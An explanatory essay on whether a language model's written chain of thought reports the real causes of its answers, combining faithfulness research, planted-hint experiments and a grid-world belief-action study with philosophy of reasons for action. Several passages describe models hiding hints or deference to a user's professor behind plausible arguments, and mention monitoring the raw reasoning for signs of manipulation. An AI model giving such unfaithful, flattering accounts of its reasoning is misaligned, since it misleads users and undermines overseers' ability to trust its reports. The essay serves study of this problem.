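# Whether a language model's stated reasoning gives the real causes of its outputs

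## Stated reasons and the causes of an output

Many current large language models write out some reasoning before they give an answer. People tend to read that reasoning as an explanation of the answer, but the considerations it states may not be the ones that produced the answer. Machine learning researchers study this gap with experiments, and philosophers of action have long argued about a similar gap between the reasons a person gives and the causes of what she does.

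Suppose a student asks a model which measure would most reduce traffic in a town centre: (A) a new bus line, (B) a charge for driving in, (C) wider pavements or (D) a ring road. She adds that her professor favours B. The model writes that a charge raises the cost of every trip, that drivers respond quickly to cost, that a bus line takes years to change habits and that a ring road attracts new traffic. It answers B without mentioning the professor. Suppose also that without the student's remark, the model would most often have answered A, with an equally tidy argument for buses. The argument for B may still be good, but a reader who takes it as the explanation for the answer misses the influence of the professor's view.

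### How a model produces reasoning and an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected nodes whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the text that matter most for the next step.

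A chain of thought is the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". The model uses these tokens, like any others in the text, to calculate everything that follows, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But attention reaches back over the whole text, so the model can also draw on the remark about the professor when it produces the letter B. The remark can tilt the argument towards B, or it can influence the answer directly. Nothing in the design forces the model to mention either influence in its reasoning.

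The software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can give B on one run (one sampled response) and A on the next. The claim that the remark caused the answer is therefore first a claim about probabilities, and only then about a single response. Suppose the model answers B in 40 of 100 runs without the remark and in 80 of 100 runs with it. If the remark never pushes a run away from B, then about 40 of those 80 runs would have given B anyway, and the remark made the difference in the other half. A reader with one transcript can't tell which half it belongs to.

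Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that its nodes pass along during the calculation. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one piece of information from those numbers, such as whether the model is already leaning toward B before it has written any reasoning. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

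Either prompting or training can get a language model to write a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, which was enough for PaLM 540B, a Google model, to reach the best accuracy of the time on a set of maths word problems. Even the bare instruction "Let's think step by step" works, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a reasoning model has been trained to write a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes an early one, o1, which learned through reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a reward) to break problems into simpler steps, correct its mistakes and drop approaches that weren't working. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each,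 against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

Gains of that size are good evidence that reasoning before answering helps on hard problems, but much weaker evidence that the text reports everything that shaped the answer. A reward for good answers favours text that helps produce them, even if that text leaves a great deal out.

Users of commercial reasoning models often never see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns it. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, an empty field. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse, and *Preserved thinking* names distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. In 2024, OpenAI gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as its reasons for hiding the raw text. It wanted to be able to search that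 text for signs of manipulation, for example. This required not training the model to make its chain of thought comply with policy, and OpenAI did not want to show users text produced without such training.

Testing faithfulness on summaries tests the summarizing model as well as the model that produced the reasoning. If the student saw only a summary, the professor's absence from it proves little, because the summarizing model might have dropped a line about deferring to the professor. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the student cannot check this.

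### Influence, report and persuasion

Three questions about written reasoning are easy to confuse: whether it influenced the model's answer, whether it reports what influenced that answer, and whether it convinces a reader. These questions can have different answers for the same text.

Suppose the remark about the professor tilts the argument towards B, and the argument then determines the answer. Removing the argument would change the answer, so the argument had an influence, but it doesn't report the remark. Now suppose the remark fixes the answer at once, and the model then writes that it is choosing B because the professor does. This text is accurate but had no influence on the answer. The argument about road charges is equally persuasive whether or not it influenced the answer.

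Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the standard terms for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper predates chain-of-thought prompting, but it discusses a similar case, in which a text generator learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Such training pushes the explanations towards plausibility but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it argument, so there is reason to expect that their stated reasoning will also be more plausible than faithful.

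Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which would do more harm than explanations that look bad. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although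 the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

Finally, they argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it doesn't match the model's process. It is therefore more useful to establish whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given kind of task or range of inputs, than whether it is perfectly faithful.

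Despite warnings, some papers still assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% rest their methods or safety claims on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 do. The figures are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

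### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues also define faithfulness more exactly. They call an explanation faithful when it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output, meaning a simplified account that keeps the causally important parts and gets the relations between them right. A chain of thought doesn't have to describe every operation in the network, but it must meet four requirements.

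Causal relevance means that each step should affect the conclusion. The suggested check is to replace a step with its negation. In the traffic example, a researcher would change the line about cost to "a charge leaves the cost of every trip unchanged" and let the model continue from there. If the model still answers B just as often, the original line did not affect its answer.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model correctly works out a longest side of 13 and a perimeter of 30. If the prompt also includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32, the model may do the same working, copy 32 into the last line and never mention the hint. The traffic answer fails in the same way if the professor's remark would have led the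 model to answer B whatever argument it wrote. If the remark instead biased the argument, and the argument then led to B, the answer does depend on the reasoning, and the fault is that the argument leaves out the remark's influence.

That is a failure of completeness, which requires the reasoning to disclose every critical cause. The traffic argument is incomplete on either version of the story, as long as the remark affected the answer. The omission is realistic, since models mostly did not mention the hint in the planted-hint tests that Barez and colleagues review. The requirement has no obvious threshold. A remark that raises the number of runs answering B from 40 in 100 to 80 is surely critical, while one that raises it from 40 to 42 probably isn't. Somewhere in between, whether the remark is critical becomes a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect.

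Soundness requires the steps to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness. A chain of thought is unsound if it gives the triangle's longest side as 16 and a few lines later adds it in as 13, with no correction in between. The traffic argument could be sound, even the one a transport economist would give, and still omit the professor.

Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then describe all four properties, including soundness, as jointly necessary. Their first statement is the better one. If a model reached B through a mistake, a sound account of its reasoning would be false, because a faithful account has to include the mistake.

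Relevance and dependence concern whether the text influenced the answer, while completeness concerns whether the text reports what influenced it. A model that chose B because of the professor, and then truthfully said so, would fail the negation check because reversing that line would not change the answer. That result may be sensible for monitoring, since text that doesn't affect the output is a poor thing to rely on. But "faithfulness" most naturally means that the stated reasoning correctly reports the causes of an output, and the model's statement is faithful in that sense.

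### Causes that are not reasons

The causes of the answer B include the wording of the question, the model's weights, the remark about the professor and the random draw that selected B in that run. The random draw helps to explain the answer, but it isn't a reason for answering B because it doesn't count in favour of B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, and explanatory reasons, which explain why she acted. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, that consideration both favours the tax and motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's firm sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but gives her, as minister, no reason to introduce it. Othello's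 motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. Because she has been faithful, infidelity can't explain the killing. His belief that she was unfaithful can explain it, and so can his jealousy, but neither is a consideration he acts on.

The professor's remark could be more than one of these kinds of reason. An expert's opinion is evidence, so it is at least some normative reason to answer B. If the model treats the opinion as evidence, it is also a motivating reason, so far as that notion fits a language model. But the remark may have made the model more likely to produce the letter B just by putting that letter in the text. In that case it is only an explanatory reason. The transcript could be identical in both cases. Replacing the professor with a coin toss would help to tell them apart, because if the coin toss sways the model as much as the professor does, the effect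 doesn't depend on expertise.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a similar problem in people. When asked to choose among identical items, people tend to pick the one on the right and then explain the choice by some superior feature of the item. One reading is that they don't know their real reasons. Another is that the bias made the right-hand item seem better, and they chose it because it seemed better. On the second reading, the argument about road charges in the traffic question could accurately state what the model based its answer on, but not fully explain why the model favoured that argument. This defence works only if the argument led to the answer. If the model would have answered B anyway, the argument is a rationalization, a defence of an answer reached on other grounds.

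According to the same edition, a motivating reason serves as a premise in the reasoning, "if any", that leads someone to act. This qualification allows for someone to act on a consideration without reasoning from it. The counterpart in a model would be an unstated reason, meaning a consideration that favours the output and helps to cause it but is not a premise anywhere in the chain of thought. Unlike a right-hand bias or a lucky draw, it would count in favour of the answer. Whether such reasons are possible depends on what it takes to act for a reason. The usual starting point is the belief-desire model, which explains an action by something the agent wanted and a belief about how to get it.

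## Explaining actions by beliefs and desires

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire model its best-known form in a 1963 essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Davidson (2001) reprinted the essay in *Essays on Actions and Events*, along with later essays that revise parts of it.

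### The reason someone acted on

According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He uses "pro-attitude" broadly to cover desires, urges, moral views, social conventions and private goals, whether lasting, like a lifelong love of children, or brief, like a fancy that prompts a single act. People seldom mention both the attitude and the belief. A sailor who says she is easing the jib to keep the mainsail from backing doesn't have to add that she wants to keep it from backing. Davidson calls this kind of explanation a "rationalization", using the word without its usual negative sense to mean one that gives the agent's real reason.

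A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, unknown to him, alerts a prowler that someone is home. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. In the traffic example, the model's answer of B can likewise be described as naming the road charge or as agreeing with the professor. An aim of naming the most effective measure and a belief that the charge is that measure would explain why the model named the charge, but would leave its agreement with the professor as a coincidence. Explaining the agreement would require a different pair, such as an aim of deferring to experts and a belief that this expert favours B.

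Both pairs fit the answer, so fit alone can't settle which one explains it. Davidson's argument centres on the point that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Someone who poisons Charles may want to save him pain and also want him out of the way, and she may be wrong about which motive made her do it. She can be wrong only if one motive has a relation to the act that the other lacks, and Davidson says that this relation is causation.

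Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. In an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver nearing a turn raises his arm, and we understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson agrees that the new description helps, but says it doesn't explain why the driver raised his arm. The driver might have known that he ought to signal but raised his arm only to wave to a friend. Davidson says that a causal account is the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative", but doesn't claim to have proved that no other account could work.

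By the same argument, good reasons for answer B in a chain of thought don't show that the model answered B because of them.

Davidson's critics also held that causes require laws, and that no law connects reasons with actions. He replied that a causal claim requires some law to exist, but the law need not use the same terms as the claim. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* can cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, and nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws behind human action may be neurological or physical. If Davidson is right, the fact that a language model's output follows from arithmetic on weights and activations does not rule out explaining it by the model's beliefs and desires, if it has any.

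### Deviant causal chains

A matching belief and desire can cause an action without being the reason for it. In the course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) discusses a case from Davidson's later work. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. The belief and desire give him a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

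The obvious fix is to require that the belief and desire cause the action "in the right way", but it is hard to say what the right way is. One proposal is that in ordinary action the belief and desire keep guiding the movement, and the results follow the agent's plan. Speaks asks whether a causal theory that leaves "in the right way" unexplained makes the word "because" any clearer than rival theories do. In 1963 Davidson hoped for a full set of sufficient conditions, but ten years later he concluded that he could not give one without relying on the notion of intention.

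A language model could produce an answer by a similarly deviant route. Suppose the model argues that the charge, option B, is the best measure, writes the letter B in every line, and then answers B only because the letter has come up so often. The argument supports the answer and helped to cause it, but any text with as many Bs would have had the same effect. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so an experiment that only deleted it would wrongly suggest that the model had followed the argument. A better experiment would relabel the options so that the charge became D, keep the Bs in the text, and check whether the model answered D or B.

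### Wanting something without seeing any good in it

Davidson says that a man may have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing, even as he drinks it, that it is worth doing. He uses the case to show that a pro-attitude need not be a judgement that the action is good. But the case also raises a problem for his account, because the yen and the belief that this is a can of paint explain the drinking even though the man sees nothing in favour of it. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, considers this the most serious problem for the belief-desire model. If acting for a reason means acting on something that seems to count in favour of the action, the paint drinker has a motive but does not act for a reason.

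Davidson later held that to desire something just is to see it as desirable. Schlosser finds this unconvincing, because people commonly have desires that conflict with their own evaluations. A defender could answer that "desire" is a technical term here, reserved for cases where a person sees some good in the goal. Schlosser accepts that his objection isn't decisive.

People do many things for reasons without deliberating, so the alternative view that a person's reasons are whatever she weighs in conscious deliberation excludes far too much. It does handle the case of the paint drinker, but Schlosser knows of no one who holds it in its pure form.

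When people deliberate, they rarely mention their desires. In one of Schlosser's examples, Mona is thinking about a weekend in Paris. She considers that she has never been there and that the Louvre has a great exhibition on, but she doesn't consider her desire to see it. Defenders of the belief-desire model reply that the desire influences her without her thinking about it, and explains why those facts matter to her. On this version of the model, even sincere reasoning usually leaves out the desire, which is half of the explanation.

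The traffic argument also leaves out the aim of naming the most effective measure. Readers wouldn't miss it, because the question makes that aim obvious. But if the model instead aimed to agree with the professor, the text could leave that out too, and readers would assume the wrong aim without noticing.

### Dispositions, conscious states and premises

The belief-desire model leaves open what form the beliefs and desires take, and the answer determines where one should look for them.

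Beliefs and desires might be standing dispositions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes a definition by Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The evidence for a disposition is a pattern of behaviour across many situations. A researcher could ask the traffic question hundreds of times, with the professor favouring each option in turn. If the answers matched the option the professor favoured, that would be good evidence that the model is disposed to defer, whatever the chains of thought contained. The written reasoning would be further behaviour to fit into the pattern.

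They might instead be conscious states, such as the thought that crosses a driver's mind when he notices his turn. A person's account of her reasoning would then be testimony about those states, and could be mistaken or partial. Whether language models have conscious states is an open question, so the nearest counterpart is whatever the model represents during a particular run. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would hold its standing representations, while its activations would hold the ones in use. A probe can look for the representations in use directly, whereas a chain of thought could at best report them.

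Finally, the beliefs and desires might be premises that the model states in its reasoning and from which it draws its answer. The chain of thought is the place to look for the explanation only on this reading, because the text would then contain the reasons themselves and not just evidence of them. Under Davidson's causal requirement, the premises would still have to cause the answer, which researchers test by editing the text.

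Davidson says that for any action done for a reason, we can construct the premises of an argument that shows something desirable about the action. He offers this argument as part of his analysis of what a reason is, not as a record of anyone's thinking. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, likewise describes motivating reasons as what would appear as premises in a reconstruction of the agent's reasoning. That reasoning may be implicit, so the reconstruction can contain premises that no one ever stated.

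The idea that stated premises are the real causes is more plausible for language models than for people, because the tokens a model writes feed into the calculation of its answer. But the belief-desire account of action does not support this idea. Someone who reads a chain of thought as the explanation of an answer is also assuming that whatever caused the answer appears in the text.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

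Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations. In one study they discuss, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using the model's activations, probes classified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Other studies indicate that models' outputs depend on such internal states.

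Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act less conclusive. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. Coding agents provide some evidence of beliefs and desires in this sense. They break a large task into parts, write and test code over many steps, and change course when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that they believe something about the state of the code, want to meet the user's specification and intend to follow the current plan. Most of these systems act only through text, but this matters little, because a person who could act only through text might still have beliefs and desires.

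One objection to explaining a language-model agent's actions by beliefs and desires is that its goals come from a user's prompt. Another is that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Both objections seem weak against Davidson's version of the belief-desire model. An employee who carries out instructions acts for reasons, and Davidson's pro-attitudes include social conventions and passing fancies, which need not be self-chosen or lasting.

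Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They offer two possible replies but leave the question open. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour, in which case a model's statements could differ from its beliefs.

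The replies have opposite consequences for reading a chain of thought. If each conversation is a separate agent, the student's remark about her professor could have produced an agent that really believes the case for a road charge. If the model instead has a stable goal of pleasing the user, the case for the charge is a means to that goal, and the chain of thought is the least likely place to find the goal stated.

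### Reason explanations in explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI build tools to explain the outputs of machine learning models. People often talk as if these tools show a model's reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum and colleagues defend showing reasons as a goal. They argue that a person who has to take responsibility for a decision made with an AI system's advice needs an explanation of that advice, and that an explanation by reasons suits this purpose especially well.

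Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explainable AI tools cannot provide reason explanations, whichever theory of reasons one accepts. If reasons are causes or dispositions, as Davidson held, it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to treating something as favouring a decision. If a reason explanation instead interprets a decision by showing it in a good light from the decision-maker's point of view, the decision-maker must have recognizable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer accurately when asked why the decision-maker thought this a good thing to do. Graff argues that opaque models and the tools for explaining them meet neither condition. He recommends treating the tools' outputs as causal explanations, since talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

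Graff's argument is convincing for a tool that highlights influential words. If the tool highlighted "professor" in the student's question, she would learn that the word mattered, but not whether the model took the professor's opinion as evidence. The argument is weaker against a chain of thought, which does answer such questions in terms of recognizable concerns. But a chain of thought may not meet Graff's demand for accuracy, since it can be plausible without being faithful.

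### Measuring beliefs and values in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated a model's beliefs and values separately and checked whether its actions fitted them. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a simple game on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 games. For comparison, they forced the model to choose a move at each step before writing any reasoning.

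They estimated beliefs by training probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate values they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would make those choices likely. Their value model gives each state *s* of the game a score *g(s)*. If *T(s,a)* is the state that results from making move *a* in state *s*, the value model gives that move the probability

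$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(g(T(s,a)))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(g(T(s,a')))}$$

so moves that lead to higher-scoring states are more likely.

The regret of a move is the difference between the score of the best available move and the score of the move the model made. Since the probes give only a probability distribution *q* over states, Okcu and colleagues take the average regret under that distribution. They split this average, Δ, into two parts, so that Δ = *R* + *I*, where

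$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a))]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a'))]$$

*R* is the belief-action gap, the amount the model loses by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. *I* is the value of perfect information, the amount the model would still lose if it made that move, because those beliefs are uncertain.

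Suppose the probes give a 75% probability that the model is in cell X and a 25% probability that it is in cell Y. Moving up scores 4 from X and 0 from Y, moving left scores 0 from X and 4 from Y, and the other moves score 0. Moving up then has an expected score of 3 and moving left has 1, while a player who knew the cell could always score 4. If the model moves left, its expected regret is 3, the sum of a belief-action gap of 2 (3 − 1) and an information value of 1 (4 − 3). If it moves up, the gap is 0 and its expected regret is just the information value of 1.

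Over all 3,194 decisions, the averages were as follows.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (*R*) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (*I*) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by over two fifths, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. On game states not used to train them, the probes identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Random guessing among the 39 open cells would be correct 2.6% of the time. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions into line with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise. The model may still have been tracking its position despite the drop in precision. After reasoning, the probes read only the last three tokens before the action, and the model can still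 access the grid in the prompt through attention.

A bigger problem is that the 0.467 depends on value estimates that barely predict what the model does. In states not used for fitting, the value model predicted 29.2% of the moves made before reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. For the moves made before reasoning, always guessing the most common one should do better than that, because those moves were so unevenly distributed.

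The fall in the gap is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's own moves, so a large gap could mean that the model acted against its values or that the estimate of its values was wrong. The fit also improved after reasoning, and a better fit would tend to shrink the gap because the chosen move would more often have the highest score. They also fitted the two value models separately, so the figures before and after reasoning are not on a common scale.

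Okcu and colleagues checked whether their method could recover a consistent set of values at all. In a related experiment with a four-room grid, they replaced the model's moves with the best possible ones, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information for an orderly ranking of moves, but the model's actual moves don't follow a ranking that this method can find. The safest conclusion is that after reasoning, the model's choices looked more like those of an agent with stable goals. An interpretationist would count that as only weak evidence for attributing desires when the attributed desires still fail to predict most of the moves. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" and "value" only as labels for what they measured.

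They also tracked the model's preferences during the reasoning in 1,276 of the decisions. They interrupted the text at up to 80 points, forced a choice at each, and recorded when the preferred move stopped changing. The median was 49% of the way through the text. In 753 decisions, the text explicitly stated the chosen move, which a reader would naturally take as the moment of decision. The preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

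The text before that point may still have affected the decision. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and in about two thirds of the sentences up to then, the model was working out the layout of the grid. Substituting reasoning from a different decision also tended to redirect the model's choice. So the findings are compatible with the model reaching its decision by reasoning and then continuing to write.

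Corrected beliefs don't seem to explain many of the changes. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers stopped the model along the way and asked it whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did any answer go from wrong to right or right to wrong. But the questions covered only the model's immediate surroundings. A new belief about which route was shorter could have changed the move without changing any of the six answers, and so could a change in how much weight the model gave to something it already knew.

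## Acting on values without reflecting on them

Non-reflective valuing means treating something as worth favouring, in what one notices, weighs and does, without judging or stating that it is. For example, a teacher may ask shy pupils easier questions and wait longer for their answers without ever having considered whether they need encouragement. Philosophers disagree about whether she acts for a reason. If she does, an honest record of all her explicit reasoning would still leave out some of her reasons.

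### The regress of deliberation

*Practical Deliberation is Normative* defines deliberation as a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind about a question. In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that if people had to deliberate before they could act for a reason, they could never act for one. Nakane's *Acting for Reasons and Practical Reasoning* also sets out their argument, which goes as follows.

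1. Deliberating is something people do voluntarily.
2. Whatever people do voluntarily, they do for reasons.
3. Suppose that whatever people do for reasons owes this to an earlier act of deliberation.
4. Then every act of deliberation needs an earlier one, which needs an earlier one still, without end.
5. Nobody has completed an endless series of deliberations, yet people do act for reasons. The supposition in step 3 is therefore false.

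Suppose a woman spends an evening weighing a job offer because the decision matters and the offer expires on Friday. She has reasons to deliberate, but she did not first deliberate about whether to do so. If she had, she would have had reasons for that too, and at some point she must have started deliberating without first deliberating about whether to start.

Arpaly and Schroeder apply the argument both to deliberation that accompanies an action and to deliberation that the agent could have carried out but didn't. Accompanying deliberation would require infinitely many deliberations at once. Merely possible deliberation has a further problem if Davidson was right that a reason must cause the action, because a deliberation that never happened can't have caused it.

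They conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons in a way that is neither voluntary nor deliberative. According to Nakane, they think this only requires one mental state to cause another because of the logical relations between them. Deliberation is then a useful tool that people use through this more basic capacity.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. The woman might start worrying about the offer without choosing to, and a critic could say that some deliberation starts for no reason and that the regress stops there. The critic would then have to accept that every action done for a reason depends on mental activity that isn't done for a reason. Nakane observes that the argument works only if "voluntary" already implies that the agent understands some purpose as her reason. A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's later book *In Praise of Desire* finds the regress argument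 "somewhat inconclusive" and thinks that opponents have several defences left.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that deliberation isn't always what makes an action count as done for a reason. Everyday examples are better evidence that people often act for reasons without deliberating. In one of Schlosser's examples, Pete sees thick clouds and takes an umbrella out of habit. The clouds are plainly his reason for taking it, though he hasn't weighed anything.

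Only the prompt comes before the first sentence of a chain of thought. If a model opens its answer to the traffic question with the cost of driving, no earlier reasoning can explain why it began there. The model may have been responding to a reason, or its choice may merely have had a cause, and the regress argument doesn't help to decide which.

### Recognizing a reason as a reason

Christine Korsgaard holds that acting rationally doesn't require deliberation, but does require more than having a belief and a desire that cause the action. She imagines a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His belief that he is looking at a pencil sharpener and his desire for a drink together cause the action, but he isn't acting rationally. If he had been conditioned to put coins in drinks machines instead, the habit would be sensible, but Korsgaard thinks he would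 be no more rational, because he would still contribute nothing himself.

To solve this problem, she requires that a person recognize a consideration as a reason and be motivated by that recognition. McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, calls this the guidance condition. Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a reason*, similarly describes being motivated by a reason as responding to something while conscious that the response is appropriate.

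In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein gives an example that supports her. Someone with an extreme fear of fire hears a fire alarm, panics and sprints to the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and it causes him to leave, but not because it is a good reason. So he does not act for that reason.

Peter Railton objected that the guidance condition leads to a regress of its own. In McAninch's illustration, a person wants more professional satisfaction and believes that a new job would provide it. Korsgaard adds that he must recognize this belief and desire as a reason to look for a new job. But if the belief and desire can just happen to him, so can the recognition. Some attitude he knows nothing about might have produced it. Requiring him to recognize the recognition as a reason raises the same problem, because that further recognition could also just happen to him.

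Korsgaard's answer appeals to principles that a person follows just by acting, such as taking the means to one's ends. She compares them to propelling oneself through water, which is part of what swimming is. Someone who splashes about and sinks is swimming badly, and we can criticize him by that standard because he is trying to meet it. If a principle of this kind guides the recognition, perhaps no further recognition is needed.

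McAninch replies with a dilemma. If following the principle requires recognizing it as a reason, the regress continues. If it doesn't, a person can be active and rational without such recognition, and Korsgaard can no longer justify requiring it when people act for ordinary reasons. McAninch concludes that acting for a reason doesn't require recognizing it as one, and this seems right unless someone can explain why principles and ordinary reasons should differ.

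Nakane offers another reply on Korsgaard's side, arguing that taking something as a reason need not be an act. A belief, for example, isn't an act, but it still belongs to the person who holds it and doesn't merely happen in her. This reply blocks Arpaly and Schroeder's regress, which concerns acts. It is less effective against Railton, since conditioning can produce beliefs too.

According to Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, many philosophers require only that a person be able to ask afterwards whether she had good reasons. This doesn't require reflection before or during the act, so it starts no regress. But the reason has already caused the act by the time she identifies it. The requirement may help determine which creatures count as rational, but it can't explain why one consideration rather than another caused a particular act. Melis and Blakey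 reject the requirement, arguing that adult reflection on evidence grows out of abilities that young children already use when they revise beliefs without reflecting.

Silverstein suggests that people can respond to the force of a reason without representing it as a reason. On this view, the panicking man still differs from someone who leaves sensibly, but neither has to think about reasons. Silverstein warns that this depends on a controversial kind of theory that explains what a reason is in other terms. For example, if a reason to leave were just a fact that leaving would serve one's aims, then responding to that fact in the right way would be enough to respond to the reason's force.

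### Huckleberry Finn, gouged photographs and the last bus

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of the slaveholders around him, and he thinks helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in. But when men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he believes he has done wrong.

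Akrasia is weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) uses the term inverse akrasia for cases in which someone acts against his moral convictions, does the right thing and seems to deserve praise for it. Huckleberry Finn does this when he protects Jim, who has escaped slavery. Every moral argument Huck could have written down favours turning Jim in. A transcript of those arguments would omit what moved him and lead a reader to predict that he would turn Jim in.

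According to the review of *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder explain Huck's lie by his intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, that everybody be treated with respect. The reviewer points out that Huck might instead desire, for its own sake, never to hand a friend to the authorities. Either desire would produce the same lie, but they would lead to different actions if the friend were planning something dreadful that the authorities could prevent, or if the runaway were a stranger. Readers of the novel can argue about what Huck would do in those cases, but they can't tell from the lie alone which value he acted on.

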